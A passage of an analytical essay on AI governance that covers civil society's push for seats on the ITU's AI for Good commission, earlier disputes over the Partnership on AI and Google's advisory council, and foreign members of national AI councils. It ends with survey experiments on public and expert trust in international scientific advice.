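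The letter may have come too late. ECNL announced it on 9 July in *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), a day after the commission had met and a day before the summit closed. The signatories welcomed the commission's creation, set no deadline and threatened no action if the ITU refused.

The ITU does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its 10 July press release, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026), described the commission's first meeting but did not mention the letter. Bogdan-Martin may have replied privately or met some of the signatories.

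On 30 June, the AI for Good Global Commission's *About Us* page described the commission as bringing together leaders from "government, business, civil society, and international institutions". By 19 August, the commission had removed "civil society" from that sentence and added that "New Commissioners are set to join", bringing a wider range of "stakeholder perspectives". The first edit made the description more accurate. The second could be a response to the letter, but no reason for either edit appears on the website.

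No new members had been named by October, when Kagame chaired an online meeting with Benioff. KT Press' *Kagame Co-Chairs Global Commission Pushing for AI Benefits to Reach Everyone* (2026) still gave the number of founding members as more than 40. Kagame told the meeting that the benefits of AI "will compound, if we all have a voice" in shaping it, which is close to what the signatories had argued.

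A similar request in 2023 had a better outcome. Before the UN had filled the seats on its High-level Advisory Body, Access Now, a digital rights organisation, and several other groups asked it to confirm that civil society would be included, according to Global Partners Digital's *Letter re High Level Advisory Board on AI* (2023). The body did include members from civil society, but the groups had asked officials to "reiterate" a commitment, so the officials may have intended to include them anyway. In 2026, by contrast, the signatories had to ask the ITU to reopen a list it had just announced.

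### Access Now's separate meeting

Access Now is not among the 37 organisations that signed the letter to the ITU. It held its own event on 15 July, a one-hour discussion called *Not AI for Good*. The speakers included Abeba Birhane, who studies the accountability of AI systems, and Luc Dockendorf, Luxembourg's ambassador for cybersecurity. Access Now mainly criticised the summit and the UN's partnerships with technology companies, some of which it considers increasingly implicated in human rights abuses and armed conflict. Giulio Coppi, its senior humanitarian officer, complained to Stokel-Walker that the summit had "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means".

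Access Now criticised the summit but did not boycott the UN's work on AI. On 7 July it had addressed the Geneva dialogue and called for binding human rights standards on surveillance technology (Access Now's *Oral Statement* (2026)). It apparently judged each forum separately. Its representative could put demands to governments at the dialogue, but the commission had no place for Access Now, so the organisation lost nothing by criticising the summit from outside.

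Neither the letter nor the event had changed the commission's membership by December. In two earlier disputes over AI bodies, the protesters had more to withhold than the commission's critics did.

### Leaving the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 so that companies could work out good practices with academics and civil society. Access Now, a member, resigned in October 2020, saying that civil society's role there was shrinking and that it had not seen the partnership change how member companies behaved. The partnership had also not supported the ban Access Now wanted on facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance.

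Access Now's leverage came from lending its name to the partnership, which could present itself as more than an industry club because its members included critics of the industry. But the partnership had around 100 member organisations, many of them non-profits, so it could still make this claim after Access Now left. The resignation drew some press coverage, and the partnership carried on without endorsing a ban.

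WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, stayed in the partnership and helped develop its guidelines on synthetic media, which cover AI-generated images, audio and video. OpenAI, TikTok, Adobe and the BBC were among the first to sign up in 2023. The guidelines were voluntary, and companies that were already worried about deepfakes might have adopted something similar anyway. Still, WITNESS could argue over the wording with the companies that would use the guidelines, which Access Now could no longer do. In 2026 WITNESS signed the letter asking the ITU for seats on its commission.

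### Google's external advisory council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people to discuss the ethics of its work on subjects such as facial recognition. The council would advise a company, not governments. One member was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research organisation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition by colleagues demanding her removal because of her statements about transgender people, gay rights and immigrants. Academics and campaigners outside the company supported them. Some critics also objected to another member, who ran a drone company.

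Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher whom Google had named to the council, had already declined to serve. Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The company said the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

The employees had asked Google to remove one person, but it closed the whole council. This was an even better result for those who considered the council a public relations exercise. But Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had kept her seat despite the criticism, later regretted losing the chance to question Google from a formal position. Google does not appear to have created a comparable public council since.

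### Why Google gave way and the others did not

Perhaps protesters succeed when the body depends on them. This fits the three AI cases fairly well, though in Google's case the company rather than the council depended on the protesters. Google needed its engineers for everything it did, and it knew they might act because in 2018 it had decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after thousands of employees protested. The Partnership on AI had other non-profit members and did not need Access Now in particular.

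The ITU's commission depends even less on its critics. The agency's member states choose its leader, and ITU reports that Bogdan-Martin won a second term in 2026. Salesforce, Nvidia and other companies provide the executives. The letter's signatories have no vote in the ITU's elections and no infrastructure to offer the commission. The seed companies that left the agricultural assessment were far richer than any campaign group, but they could not stop it either, because governments had the power to approve the text.

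Another possibility is that protests work against bodies that need public approval. Google had created its council largely to show that it listened to outsiders, so the council lost much of its use once its membership became a scandal. The Partnership on AI fits this explanation less well, because it also relied on its reputation as a meeting place for companies and their critics, and it survived. One resignation may not have caused enough disapproval to matter.

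The ITU's commission should also be vulnerable on this account, since it describes itself as "multistakeholder" and lists public trust among its aims. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, predicted scepticism "or even backlash" because polls showed limited public confidence in large technology companies. There is little sign that the wider public noticed the commission. Its members can meet once a year and announce projects whether or not the public approves, but they will need more approval if they want governments outside the commission to adopt their ideas on regulation.

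Dependence therefore explains the outcomes somewhat better than the need for approval does, but three cases are too few to be sure. Google faced both kinds of pressure. Acquisti's refusal alone did not make the company give way, which suggests that the staff mattered more than outside experts, but the petition also had outside support and much press attention.

How easily each organization could act may also have mattered. Google could close a council that had never met without asking anybody. Closing a commission co-chaired by a president would embarrass the ITU, but nobody asked it to do that. The ITU could still easily add a few academics and campaigners before the members meet at the next summit, though the signatories have almost no power to make it do so.

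### The case for staying and the case for leaving

A critic inside a body sees drafts early and can object before the members have committed themselves. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to quit, leaving it with fewer members who will press it to improve. If every human rights group had left the Partnership on AI when Access Now did, the companies would probably have faced less resistance in writing the synthetic media guidelines.

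The main argument for leaving is that a member helps a body's reputation even when it loses every argument, because outsiders often judge the body by its membership. Membership also takes staff time, which a small organisation could use for a lawsuit or a campaign for legislation. Access Now had concluded that the partnership was not changing the companies, and on that view each further year would have taken up its time and made the partnership look better than it was.

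A seat on the ITU's commission might have the same drawback. The Global Network Initiative, which also signed the letter, argues in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society groups should help set agendas and make decisions, not just be represented. It was writing about government summits on AI, but two or three campaigners among 44 commissioners could easily find that they too are represented without having much influence. The commission could then put "civil society" back on its website.

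Hirschman also argued that complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave. The signatories do not belong to the commission, so they cannot leave it, but many take part in other ITU events. ITU presents the WSIS Forum, which it holds alongside the AI summit, as the UN's longest-running "multi-stakeholder platform" on digital development. That description would be harder to defend if dozens of civil society groups stayed away. But the groups would lose one of the few UN meetings where they already have a hearing, which may be why they did not threaten a boycott in the letter.

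If the ITU offers seats, the groups could ask for terms before accepting. The most useful would probably be a right to publish a dissent alongside each call to action, similar to what the rules of the UN Panel and the Safety Report allow. A campaigner who lost a vote on regulation could then explain the disagreement to readers, and would have less reason to resign.

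## National AI councils with foreign members

Some governments seek foreign advisers on AI, whereas civil society groups had to ask the ITU for seats. Britain put a Canadian and an American on the board of a new AI taskforce in 2023, and Kazakhstan's president has consulted experts based in at least four other countries since 2025. There is no public record of what the British board advised. Kazakhstan's president has ordered his government to carry out one foreign adviser's recommendations, but the official announcement did not describe them.

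### The British board

Rishi Sunak's government created the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 to build a team that could test the most advanced models, and it later grew into the AI Security Institute. In its first progress report, in September 2023, the Taskforce named seven initial members of an expert advisory board (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The members included Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, and Paul Christiano, an American who co-founded the Alignment Research Center and had led a research team at OpenAI.

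The other five members were British: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security; Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges; and Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, who was helping to prepare the Bletchley summit for Sunak. All of them except Stokes-Lampard held government posts, although BusinessCloud, a business news site, called the board "external".

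Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, reported to both Sunak and the technology secretary. The board advised the Taskforce, so there was probably only one intermediary between its two foreign members and the prime minister.

How often the board met and what it recommended are not public, and there is no evidence that it changed a decision. Leading developers had promised the Taskforce access to their models, one of its main achievements, before Hogarth announced the board's members. The same progress report announced a partnership with ARC Evals, a group at Christiano's centre that later became the testing organisation METR. Christiano may have recommended it, but ARC Evals had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which few other groups had done, so Hogarth's team could easily have chosen it without his help.

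The technology industry does not seem to have minded the foreign members. *Frontier AI Taskforce*, a notice from the industry's trade association, techUK, listed the board's members and their roles without objection. Bengio praised the British government for taking the lead in international coordination on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain's AI task force aims to tackle cybersecurity threats*. There is also no sign that British researchers or campaigners objected to the two foreign members, perhaps because the board published nothing and so gave them little to dispute.

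The board may have mattered more for the posts its foreign members took next. Within two months Britain asked Bengio to chair the Safety Report, though ministers could have known his work without the board. In 2024 the American government appointed Christiano head of safety at its own new AI institute.

### Kazakhstan's council

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev announced Kazakhstan's AI council on a visit to Abu Dhabi in January 2025. He called it an "International Advisory Council" that would operate "under my supervision" (President of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *The Head of State held a meeting with experts*, 2025). He then created it by decree as the Council for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, which drafts recommendations for national programmes and strategies (The Caspian Post's *President Tokayev Launches AI Council to Drive Kazakhstan’s Tech-Fueled Future*). Tokayev had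 also put a foreign scientist, the American Nobel laureate George Smoot, on an earlier council (Kazinform's *Tokayev signs decree to establish National Council for Science and Technology*).

Nine people from outside the country spoke at the first two meetings of Kazakhstan's AI council, according to the President of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev held the first meeting of the Council* (2025) and Qazinform's *Kazakhstan set to introduce AI in industry*. These accounts give the speakers' posts but not their nationalities, and some speakers may have been guests rather than members.

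| Speaker | Post | Based in | Meetings addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebtesam Almazrouei | Chair of a UN "AI for Good" initiative | United Arab Emirates | Both |
| Omar Al Olama | Minister of state for AI | United Arab Emirates | First |
| Alexander Khanin | Founder of Polynome Group | United Arab Emirates | First |
| Merouane Debbah | Professor at Khalifa University | United Arab Emirates | Second |
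| John Hopcroft | Computer scientist and Turing Award winner | United States | Both |
| Olaf Groth | Chief executive of Cambrian Futures | United States | Both |
| Pradeep Khosla | Chancellor of the University of California, San Diego | United States | First |
| Kai-Fu Lee | Chief executive of Sinovation Ventures | China | Both |
| Richard Stirling | Chief executive of Oxford Insights | Britain | Both |

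Lee was born in Taiwan, studied in the United States and runs his companies from Beijing. Almazrouei, Khanin and Debbah had all joined Tokayev's discussion in Abu Dhabi, so Tokayev seems to have recruited partly from people he had already met.

Tokayev chairs the council, which meets about twice a year. It met in Astana in October 2025, in Almaty in May 2026 (Samruk-Kazyna, *The second meeting of the Council for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and in Astana on 2 October 2026. At each meeting, Tokayev proposes a topic for the next one. The council began with education, then turned to the digital economy and industry, and will take up transport and logistics next. These topics are mostly about how to use AI rather than the risks of the most capable models.

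A presidential decree on AI in secondary schools is the best evidence that a foreign member influenced policy. It orders the "practical implementation of recommendations" that Lee made as a member of the council, according to gov.kz's *The Head of State has signed the Decree*. The government had until 1 June 2026 to propose a pilot project and until 1 September to approve standards for using AI in schools. Few governments name an adviser in a legal act, as this one did. But outsiders need to know what Lee recommended to compare it with the pilot, and the details matter because he also runs 01.ai, which develops AI models.

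The council's contribution to other measures is less clear. At its first meeting Tokayev told the government to plan an AI research university, digital profiles of students' progress and an online platform for retraining people who lose their jobs. He gave these orders in his own speech, and nothing published shows that a foreign member had suggested them. A year later he described the university as a decision of the council, according to 365info.kz's *Токаев провел третье заседание Совета по развитию искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Teaching was due to start there in September 2026 (gov.kz's *President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev Visits the Alem.ai Artificial Intelligence Center*).

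At the October 2026 meeting, Tokayev praised the voluntary accord that Donald Trump and six American technology companies had just signed. He said it could become the basis of a UN treaty and told the council to prepare proposals for the G20 summit in Miami in December (Bulatkulova, 2026, *Tokayev Urges AI-Driven Industrial Transformation, Proposes ‘Washington Model’ for Global AI Governance*). An adviser who doubted that Washington would accept such a treaty would have had to contradict Tokayev about an idea he had already announced.

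Tokayev told the members that the council "has already proven its practical importance" (Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to present its vision for international AI regulation at G20*). State-owned businesses seem content with it. The head of Samruk-Kazyna, a sovereign wealth fund with more than $88 billion in assets, called for faster adoption of AI in his speech to the council. There is no public record of objections from Kazakh researchers, private companies or civil society, but this is weak evidence of approval because criticising the president's projects can be risky in Kazakhstan.

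### Two prime ministers and their own experts

In autumn 2026, Canada and the Czech Republic each announced a council that depends on the prime minister's attention and draws mostly on the country's own experts.

Mark Carney launched Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence on 2 October, the same day as the Kazakh council's third meeting. The Canadian council's 13 members include Bengio, the economist Ajay Agrawal, the former national security adviser Jody Thomas and Michelle Zatlyn, a co-founder of the American internet company Cloudflare. The government also promised to bring international experts into its discussions, according to *Власти Канады создали национальный совет по искусственному интеллекту*, a report by the Russian state media outlet Вести.ru that quotes the announcement.

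*Prime Minister Mark Carney to take 'active role'* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Carney will "play an active role" in setting the council's agenda. His office said that the council would advise the whole government, while an older council at the innovation ministry gives more technical advice to one minister. Canada also has councils on AI and labour and on AI and culture. If the councils' advice conflicts, a prime minister is better placed than any single minister to resolve it.

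Critics of the Canadian council have focused mainly on its members' politics. Western Standard's *Carney names former adviser, Liberal strategist to AI council* questioned whether the council could give "independent" advice. One member, Thomas Pitfield, was Carney's principal secretary and a digital strategist for the Liberal Party before Carney made him a senator. Another, Patrick Pichette, leads the government's new digital services organisation. When Carney gave him that job in September, Conservatives pointed out that he had donated the maximum amount to Carney's leadership campaign.

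The Czech prime minister chairs his country's council. Its members include Michal Pěchouček, the rector of the Czech Technical University, several founders of technology companies and Klára Jelínková, a vice-president of Harvard University, according to Lupa.cz, a Czech technology news site. They are unpaid. The council will coordinate the national AI strategy and prepare major decisions for the government, and the industry ministry will handle administration.

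Members of the Czech council, few of whom are foreign, can take suggestions to the prime minister, certain ministers or Lukáš Kačena, the government's commissioner for AI. Kačena wants them to do this "without intermediaries". He said the idea for the council came partly from a meeting with Singapore's ambassador, who had praised his own country's AI council.

Neither council had a public record of adopted advice by December.

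### Nationality and access

Foreign advisers can easily get credit for influence that comes from their access to a leader. Lee could put his ideas about schools to a president who signs decrees. A Kazakh professor with the same seat might have done just as well, and Lee would probably have achieved much less on a panel that reported to a deputy minister.

Comparing the four councils cannot separate these effects, because all of them have fairly direct access to the head of government. To measure the effect of nationality, one would want to compare foreign and national experts who had equal access and gave similar advice. It would also help to study foreign experts who advise only a junior official, but neither Britain nor Kazakhstan offers an example.

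Bengio's career may eventually provide a better test of whether access matters. He was a foreign member of the British board, but he is Canadian, and he sits on Carney's council and has also advised Canada's government through its older AI advisory council. If Carney's council persuades the government to adopt something the older council recommended without success, access to the prime minister would be a likely explanation, because Bengio's nationality and expertise would be the same in both cases. A change in public opinion could also explain it.

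Access to a leader is valuable because AI policy involves several departments. An education ministry cannot order an industry ministry to share its computers, but a prime minister can settle the matter in one meeting. A leader who hears experts directly may also hear warnings that officials would have softened.

A leader who sets a council's agenda can keep awkward questions off it. Carney may be more likely to read answers to questions he chose, but his council may find it harder to raise a problem he does not want to discuss. Advisers may become cautious if the person who can act on their advice can also stop inviting them. A ministry's council has less reach but is less closely tied to one politician.

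### The case against foreign advisers

Security is an obvious objection to foreign members. Keast-Butler and Collins had access to secrets that they could not automatically share with Bengio and Christiano, and higher British security clearances normally require years of residence in the country. A government can discuss secrets in separate meetings, but then the council's foreign members will not know all the reasons for a decision. The problem was probably manageable in Britain, since Bengio and Christiano came from countries that share intelligence closely with it. It could be harder in Kazakhstan if advisers based in China and the United States discussed data from Kazakh mines and power stations.

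Foreign advisers do not have to live with the policies they recommend, and a parliament may struggle to make them appear before a committee. Britain addressed this by keeping ministers accountable to Parliament for the Taskforce, and in Canada ministers and departments remain responsible for policy decisions. This arrangement works better when the advice is public, because otherwise no one can check whether a minister has ignored the advisers or blamed them unfairly.

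Another worry is that governments want famous foreigners mainly for prestige. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, called the council's experts "a truly unique group" with "unparalleled expertise" (The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Positions Itself as Regional AI Leader at Council’s First Session*). Lee said that Kazakhstan was in "a wonderful position" to connect East and West (Euronews, 2025). In an earlier post, Madiyev had cited the country's scores in an index of governments' readiness for AI by Oxford Insights, Stirling's company (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan's readiness to introduce AI into economic structures is assessed as high*). Stirling's company now rates a government that he advises, though nothing suggests that his role at the council has affected the scores.

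Advisers' prestige can be useful even if nobody follows their advice. Hogarth announced Bengio and Christiano as advisers in the same document that invited AI experts to apply for government jobs, and their names may have reassured some applicants that the Taskforce was serious.

The best reason to invite foreign members is that a country may not have enough experts of its own. When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, his department had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, but it could recruit from leading British universities and Google DeepMind. Kazakhstan had no specialised AI university when Tokayev's council first met, so it had more to gain from foreign advisers like Hopcroft. Canada needs them less because Bengio and several other leading researchers already live there.

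Foreign experts may also be less tied to domestic interests. They do not usually compete for local research grants, and few have worked on a prime minister's election campaign. But they can have commercial interests of their own, as Lee does, and a government may know less about those than about the interests of its own citizens. Experts who have built careers abroad may have some of the same independence. Jelínková, for example, presumably depends much less on Czech research funding than a professor in Prague does.

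## Surveys and experiments on trust in international experts

The national councils and the other cases differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show how much a single feature, such as an adviser's nationality, matters. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by describing an invented expert or proposal to people, changing one feature at a time, and asking what they think. They have mostly asked members of the public, who tend to care less about where experts come from than American officials do.

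### How to isolate one feature

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to groups that read slightly different texts and then answer the same question. One group might read that a government has criticised the UN, while another reads nothing. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike in age, politics and everything else, so a clear difference in their answers must come from the text.

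A conjoint experiment varies several features of a proposal at once. Respondents see two proposals side by side, choose one, and usually repeat this with several more pairs. A computer picks the features of each proposal at random.

In this invented example, 1,000 people each choose between two proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aims at either safety or innovation and applies at either the national or the international level. That makes 2,000 proposals, 500 of each of the four kinds, and the respondents choose half of them.

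| | Safety | Innovation | Both aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | 290 chosen of 500 | 230 of 500 | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |
| National | 270 chosen of 500 | 210 of 500 | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |

International proposals won 52% of the time and national ones 48%, so working at the international level raised a proposal's chances by four percentage points. Half the proposals in each row aimed at safety, so their aims do not distort this figure. Comparing the columns in the same way shows that aiming at safety raised a proposal's chances by 12 points, from 440 wins in 1,000 to 560.

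Researchers call this figure the *average marginal component effect*. Because it is an average, four points could mean that most people lean slightly towards international regulation, or that two large groups with opposite views nearly cancel each other out.

### National or international rules for AI

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) used this method with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals differed in aim, level and whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules.

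Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 points. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national regulation were only about a quarter as large. In many pairs both proposals were international or both were national, which pulls the averages towards 50%. But even when the two differed, respondents chose the international one only about 53% of the time. The order of the proposals had a larger effect, with respondents choosing the first one 56% of the time. The order was random, so this does not bias the results, but it suggests that many people did not feel strongly about the choice.

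The averages also hide large differences between countries.

| Country | Who should develop the rules | Level of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Firms, by a small margin | International |
| China | Governments | National |
| Germany | Governments | International |
| India | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | No significant preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Governments | International |
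| United States | Governments | No clear preference |

The public in the two countries that build most frontier models therefore shows no preference for international regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which favours innovation, self-regulation and national flexibility, is the least consistent with what people want, including Americans. Their conclusion is fair on innovation and self-regulation. But Americans were indifferent between national and international rules, so the survey is little evidence that the US government defied its voters by opposing the UN Panel.

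Support for international regulation was strongest for military AI, which the UN Panel is not allowed to study. It was nearly three points higher in the last of the three sets of questions than in the first. Each set began with a short text on the benefits and risks of AI, so support may depend partly on what people have just read.

All these questions were about regulation rather than advice. Somebody may want international rules but distrust a particular panel of scientists, or want national rules but be happy for the government to consult foreigners.

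### Praise, criticism and replies

In January 2015 the polling company YouGov interviewed 9,673 people in Germany, Britain and the United States for an experiment on praise and criticism of international organisations. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 their confidence in the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and either the EU or the North American free trade agreement. A control group answered straight away. The others first read a short statement praising or criticising the organisation, from governments, civil society groups or the organisation itself.

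Praise raised confidence by an average of 0.24 points and criticism lowered it by 0.28. Praise from civil society groups raised it by 0.36 points, while organisations' praise of themselves had no detectable effect. It made no difference whether a statement was about how democratic an organisation was or how well it solved problems.

The researchers concluded that criticism works better than praise, but their evidence is weak. The two effects differ by less than 0.04 points on an 11-point scale. The significance test they report compares people who read criticism with people who read praise, and these groups would differ even if criticism and praise were equally powerful. When the statement came from governments or civil society, praise had the larger effect.

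In the experiment, criticism by a government clearly lowered confidence in the WTO and the EU, but not in the UN. It had an effect only on respondents who identified with a party in government, and the effect was larger the more they trusted that government. The American attack on the UN Panel in February 2026 was a real case of such criticism. If people react to the Panel as they did to these organisations, the attack probably had most effect on Trump's supporters and little on anyone else.

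Ghassim tested whether international organisations can defend themselves against criticism. The experiments, run in 2021, involved more than 32,000 people in ten countries, including France, Indonesia, Kenya and Turkey. Criticism from governments and protests by citizens did limited damage, and the amount varied between the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization. The organisations' own statements and reforms did not raise support by themselves, but they generally cancelled out the effect of the criticism.

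This fits the earlier finding that self-praise does not work. It suggests that the UN Panel would gain little from advertising its independence but could gain from answering a specific complaint, such as the American complaint that its members were chosen secretively.

Such experiments usually measure opinions within minutes of a single statement, whereas governments may repeat a criticism for years. Longer-term evidence is somewhat reassuring for international organisations. In *Legitimacy and Communication in Global Governance*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) found that citizens' belief in the legitimacy of these organisations varies between countries and over time but has not steadily declined.

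### Authority and national influence

American officials object to the UN Panel partly because they fear losing national control over AI policy. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) examined whether ordinary people have similar concerns about climate policy. They surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. The experiment varied how much authority an international institution would have, such as whether it could decide by majority vote and whether countries would have to carry out its decisions automatically.

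On average, giving the institution more authority had no significant effect on how legitimate respondents considered it, even though they understood that their country would lose some control. Their views of its legitimacy were more closely related to how well they thought it worked and how good they thought its procedures were.

The finding about authority is more reliable than the one about procedures. The researchers assigned levels of authority at random, but respondents judged the quality of the procedures themselves, and people who already like an institution may think better of its procedures. If Americans did not mind an international body that could outvote their government, they probably would not mind one that can only write reports. Their government's objection probably reflects its own concerns more than a widespread public fear.

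Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022), in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, used a conjoint experiment to find out what kind of UN people want. Respondents chose between alternative versions of the organisation. According to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the features that varied included the distribution of votes between countries, the veto, how delegates are appointed and how binding decisions would be. The survey covered Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, according to Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for a more democratic UN.

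A six-country survey found widespread support for keeping or increasing the UN's authority over its members, and for giving more control to bodies that represent citizens directly. According to LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states*, Koenig-Archibugi said this disproved the common picture of publics hostile to international institutions. That may be too confident a conclusion to draw from six countries, though they include three of the UN's most powerful members.

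People's preferences also depended on whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence. This may help explain why Chinese respondents preferred national AI regulation in the later survey. The finding also suggests that the UN Panel's limit on how many members can share a nationality makes the Panel more acceptable in smaller countries than in the United States and China.

Good procedures may also help less on some subjects than others. Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* reports that the features of an institution affect how people see the UN Security Council and the International Monetary Fund, but probably matter little for the UN's climate body. People seem to judge that body by what they already believe about climate change. AI was not yet partisan in this way by December 2025, since Lundgren and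 Tallberg found that people's preferences about AI regulation did not depend on whether they were on the left or right. If AI becomes as partisan as climate change, a careful selection process may no longer win over people who dislike a panel's message.

### A scientist's nationality

Younger-Khan, Weidmann and Oswald (2024), in *Consistent effects of science and scientist characteristics on public trust*, tested directly whether people trust scientists from their own country more than foreign scientists. In 2023 they surveyed 8,441 people in ten countries, from democracies such as Germany to autocracies such as China. Each respondent read four short, invented news items about a scientist's discovery. They varied whether the scientist came from the respondent's own country or from the United States, except that for American respondents the foreign scientist was Chinese.

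Respondents answered six questions about the scientist and the research on a scale from 1 to 4. They rated scientists from their own country 0.015 points more responsible, but nationality had no significant effect on the other five ratings, which included the scientist's competence and honesty and whether the research should influence political decisions. By comparison, respondents were 0.125 points more willing to let research influence political decisions if it would affect 20 to 25% of the population instead of a tiny fraction.

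The researchers found few differences between political systems in how people responded to the scientists' characteristics. They had expected people to favour their compatriots, especially in autocracies, where governments often appeal to nationalism.

This is encouraging for international panels, but the test was fairly easy. One discovery was a material that stores heat in bricks, which threatens nobody, and the researchers deliberately avoided divisive subjects such as vaccines and climate change. People might react differently to a foreigner who says that their country's most successful company should delay a product.

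The same experiment is relevant to the complaint that Yoshua Bengio campaigns on AI while chairing bodies that are meant only to assess evidence. Respondents rated scientists who spoke out publicly about their work as slightly more honest than those who did not, by 0.028 points, and were slightly more willing to let the outspoken scientists' research influence policy. But these scientists only discussed the subject in public and on social media. The experiment did not test more political acts, such as signing a letter that calls for a new international body.

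Seyd (2024) found that competence is central to people's trust in scientists, which supports the idea that credibility is one of the conditions for useful advice. People also cared about how scientists behave, how they relate to the wider population, and the status of their advice to policymakers.

The way scientists present their advice can also affect trust. In another experiment, some participants read quotations from a scientist who claimed that science proved a policy right. Others read quotations from one who put forward a policy option but admitted that a single discipline could give only a partial view of the problem. The second approach reduced political polarisation in trust, mainly by raising trust among people whose politics the advice challenged.

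The UN Panel and the Safety Report avoid recommendations, partly to stay out of politics. The more trusted scientist in this experiment did suggest a policy, so experts may be able to make recommendations without losing sceptical readers, provided they are open about the limits of their knowledge. But a quotation from one scientist is very different from a report by 40 people appointed by governments, and governments may be less forgiving than survey respondents.

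### What American officials and scientists think

Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, studied people who are closer than the general public to decisions about whether a ministry uses a report. Their first experiment covered 1,249 members of the American foreign policy community: 254 current or former officials, 227 people at think tanks and 768 scholars of international relations. Each considered an invented proposal for government research funding that involved scientists based in either Germany or China. The proposal had passed peer review and was neither classified nor subject to export controls.

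About 68% of respondents would fund the project with Germany without extra conditions, but only 28% would do the same for the project with China. The figure for China was 16% among the officials and higher among the scholars.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 7,154 scientists working in the United States. The gap was smaller but still large, with 48% unconditionally supporting the German project and 30% the Chinese one. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China reacted much like those who had not, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the gap.

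| Response to the project | Policy community: Germany | Policy community: China | Scientists: Germany | Scientists: China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund it without conditions | 68.2% | 27.6% | 47.5% | 29.7% |
| Fund it with conditions | 29.6% | 59.8% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Do not fund it | 2.3% | 12.6% | 1.9% | 4.5% |

Few people rejected the Chinese project outright, but most wanted safeguards, above all that the Chinese partner should have no military ties and that nobody could use the research for surveillance. If officials in Washington think about advice in a similar way, an international panel could become more acceptable to them by publishing its Chinese members' affiliations and funding.

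The experiments differ in ways that may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that nationality hardly matters to the public. The public mostly judged American scientists, while the American experts judged partners in a rival country. Furnas and colleagues also varied where the partners worked, not their citizenship. Where a partner works is probably closer to what worries a security official, since a government has more power over a scientist at one of its own universities than over a citizen abroad. The EU panel's limit on foreign experts is based only on citizenship, so it would not address this worry.

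The penalty may also be smaller for advice than for research funding, because a joint project can send money and knowledge to China, whereas an American official who reads a report with a Chinese co-author gives China nothing. The projects included robotics and biotechnology but not frontier AI. The survey's introduction mentioned concerns about foreign influence, which may have made respondents more cautious, but it cannot explain the gap because all of them read it. Only about 4.5% of the invited scientists completed the survey. The researchers weighted the answers to make the sample more representative, but scientists with strong views on China may still have been more likely to reply.

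### Trust and use

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that public preferences increasingly affect which AI policies elected officials can credibly pursue. This is plausible for safety, where the preference was strong in most countries, but less so for international bodies. A minister is unlikely to lose an election over a three-point preference, and few voters will know whether their government has read the UN Panel's report.

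None of these experiments covered AI companies, whose cooperation many advisory bodies need. A company deciding whether to share test results has to consider its lawyers, its competitors and its own government. Public trust in the body asking for the results may matter to the company's reputation, but the experiments did not measure how much.

Even surveys of officials' trust do not measure whether they use the advice. An official in Washington may admire the Safety Report but never use it, while dam builders who wanted European carbon credits had to follow the World Commission on Dams' advice whether or not they trusted it. A survey would record the official as a supporter and perhaps the builders as opponents.

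Researchers could measure uptake more directly by giving officials the same briefing under the names of different bodies and recording who later used it in a decision. This would be harder than a survey, since ministries rarely let outsiders track their internal papers. The study would also have to run until a decision came up, which in AI policy might take a year or more.
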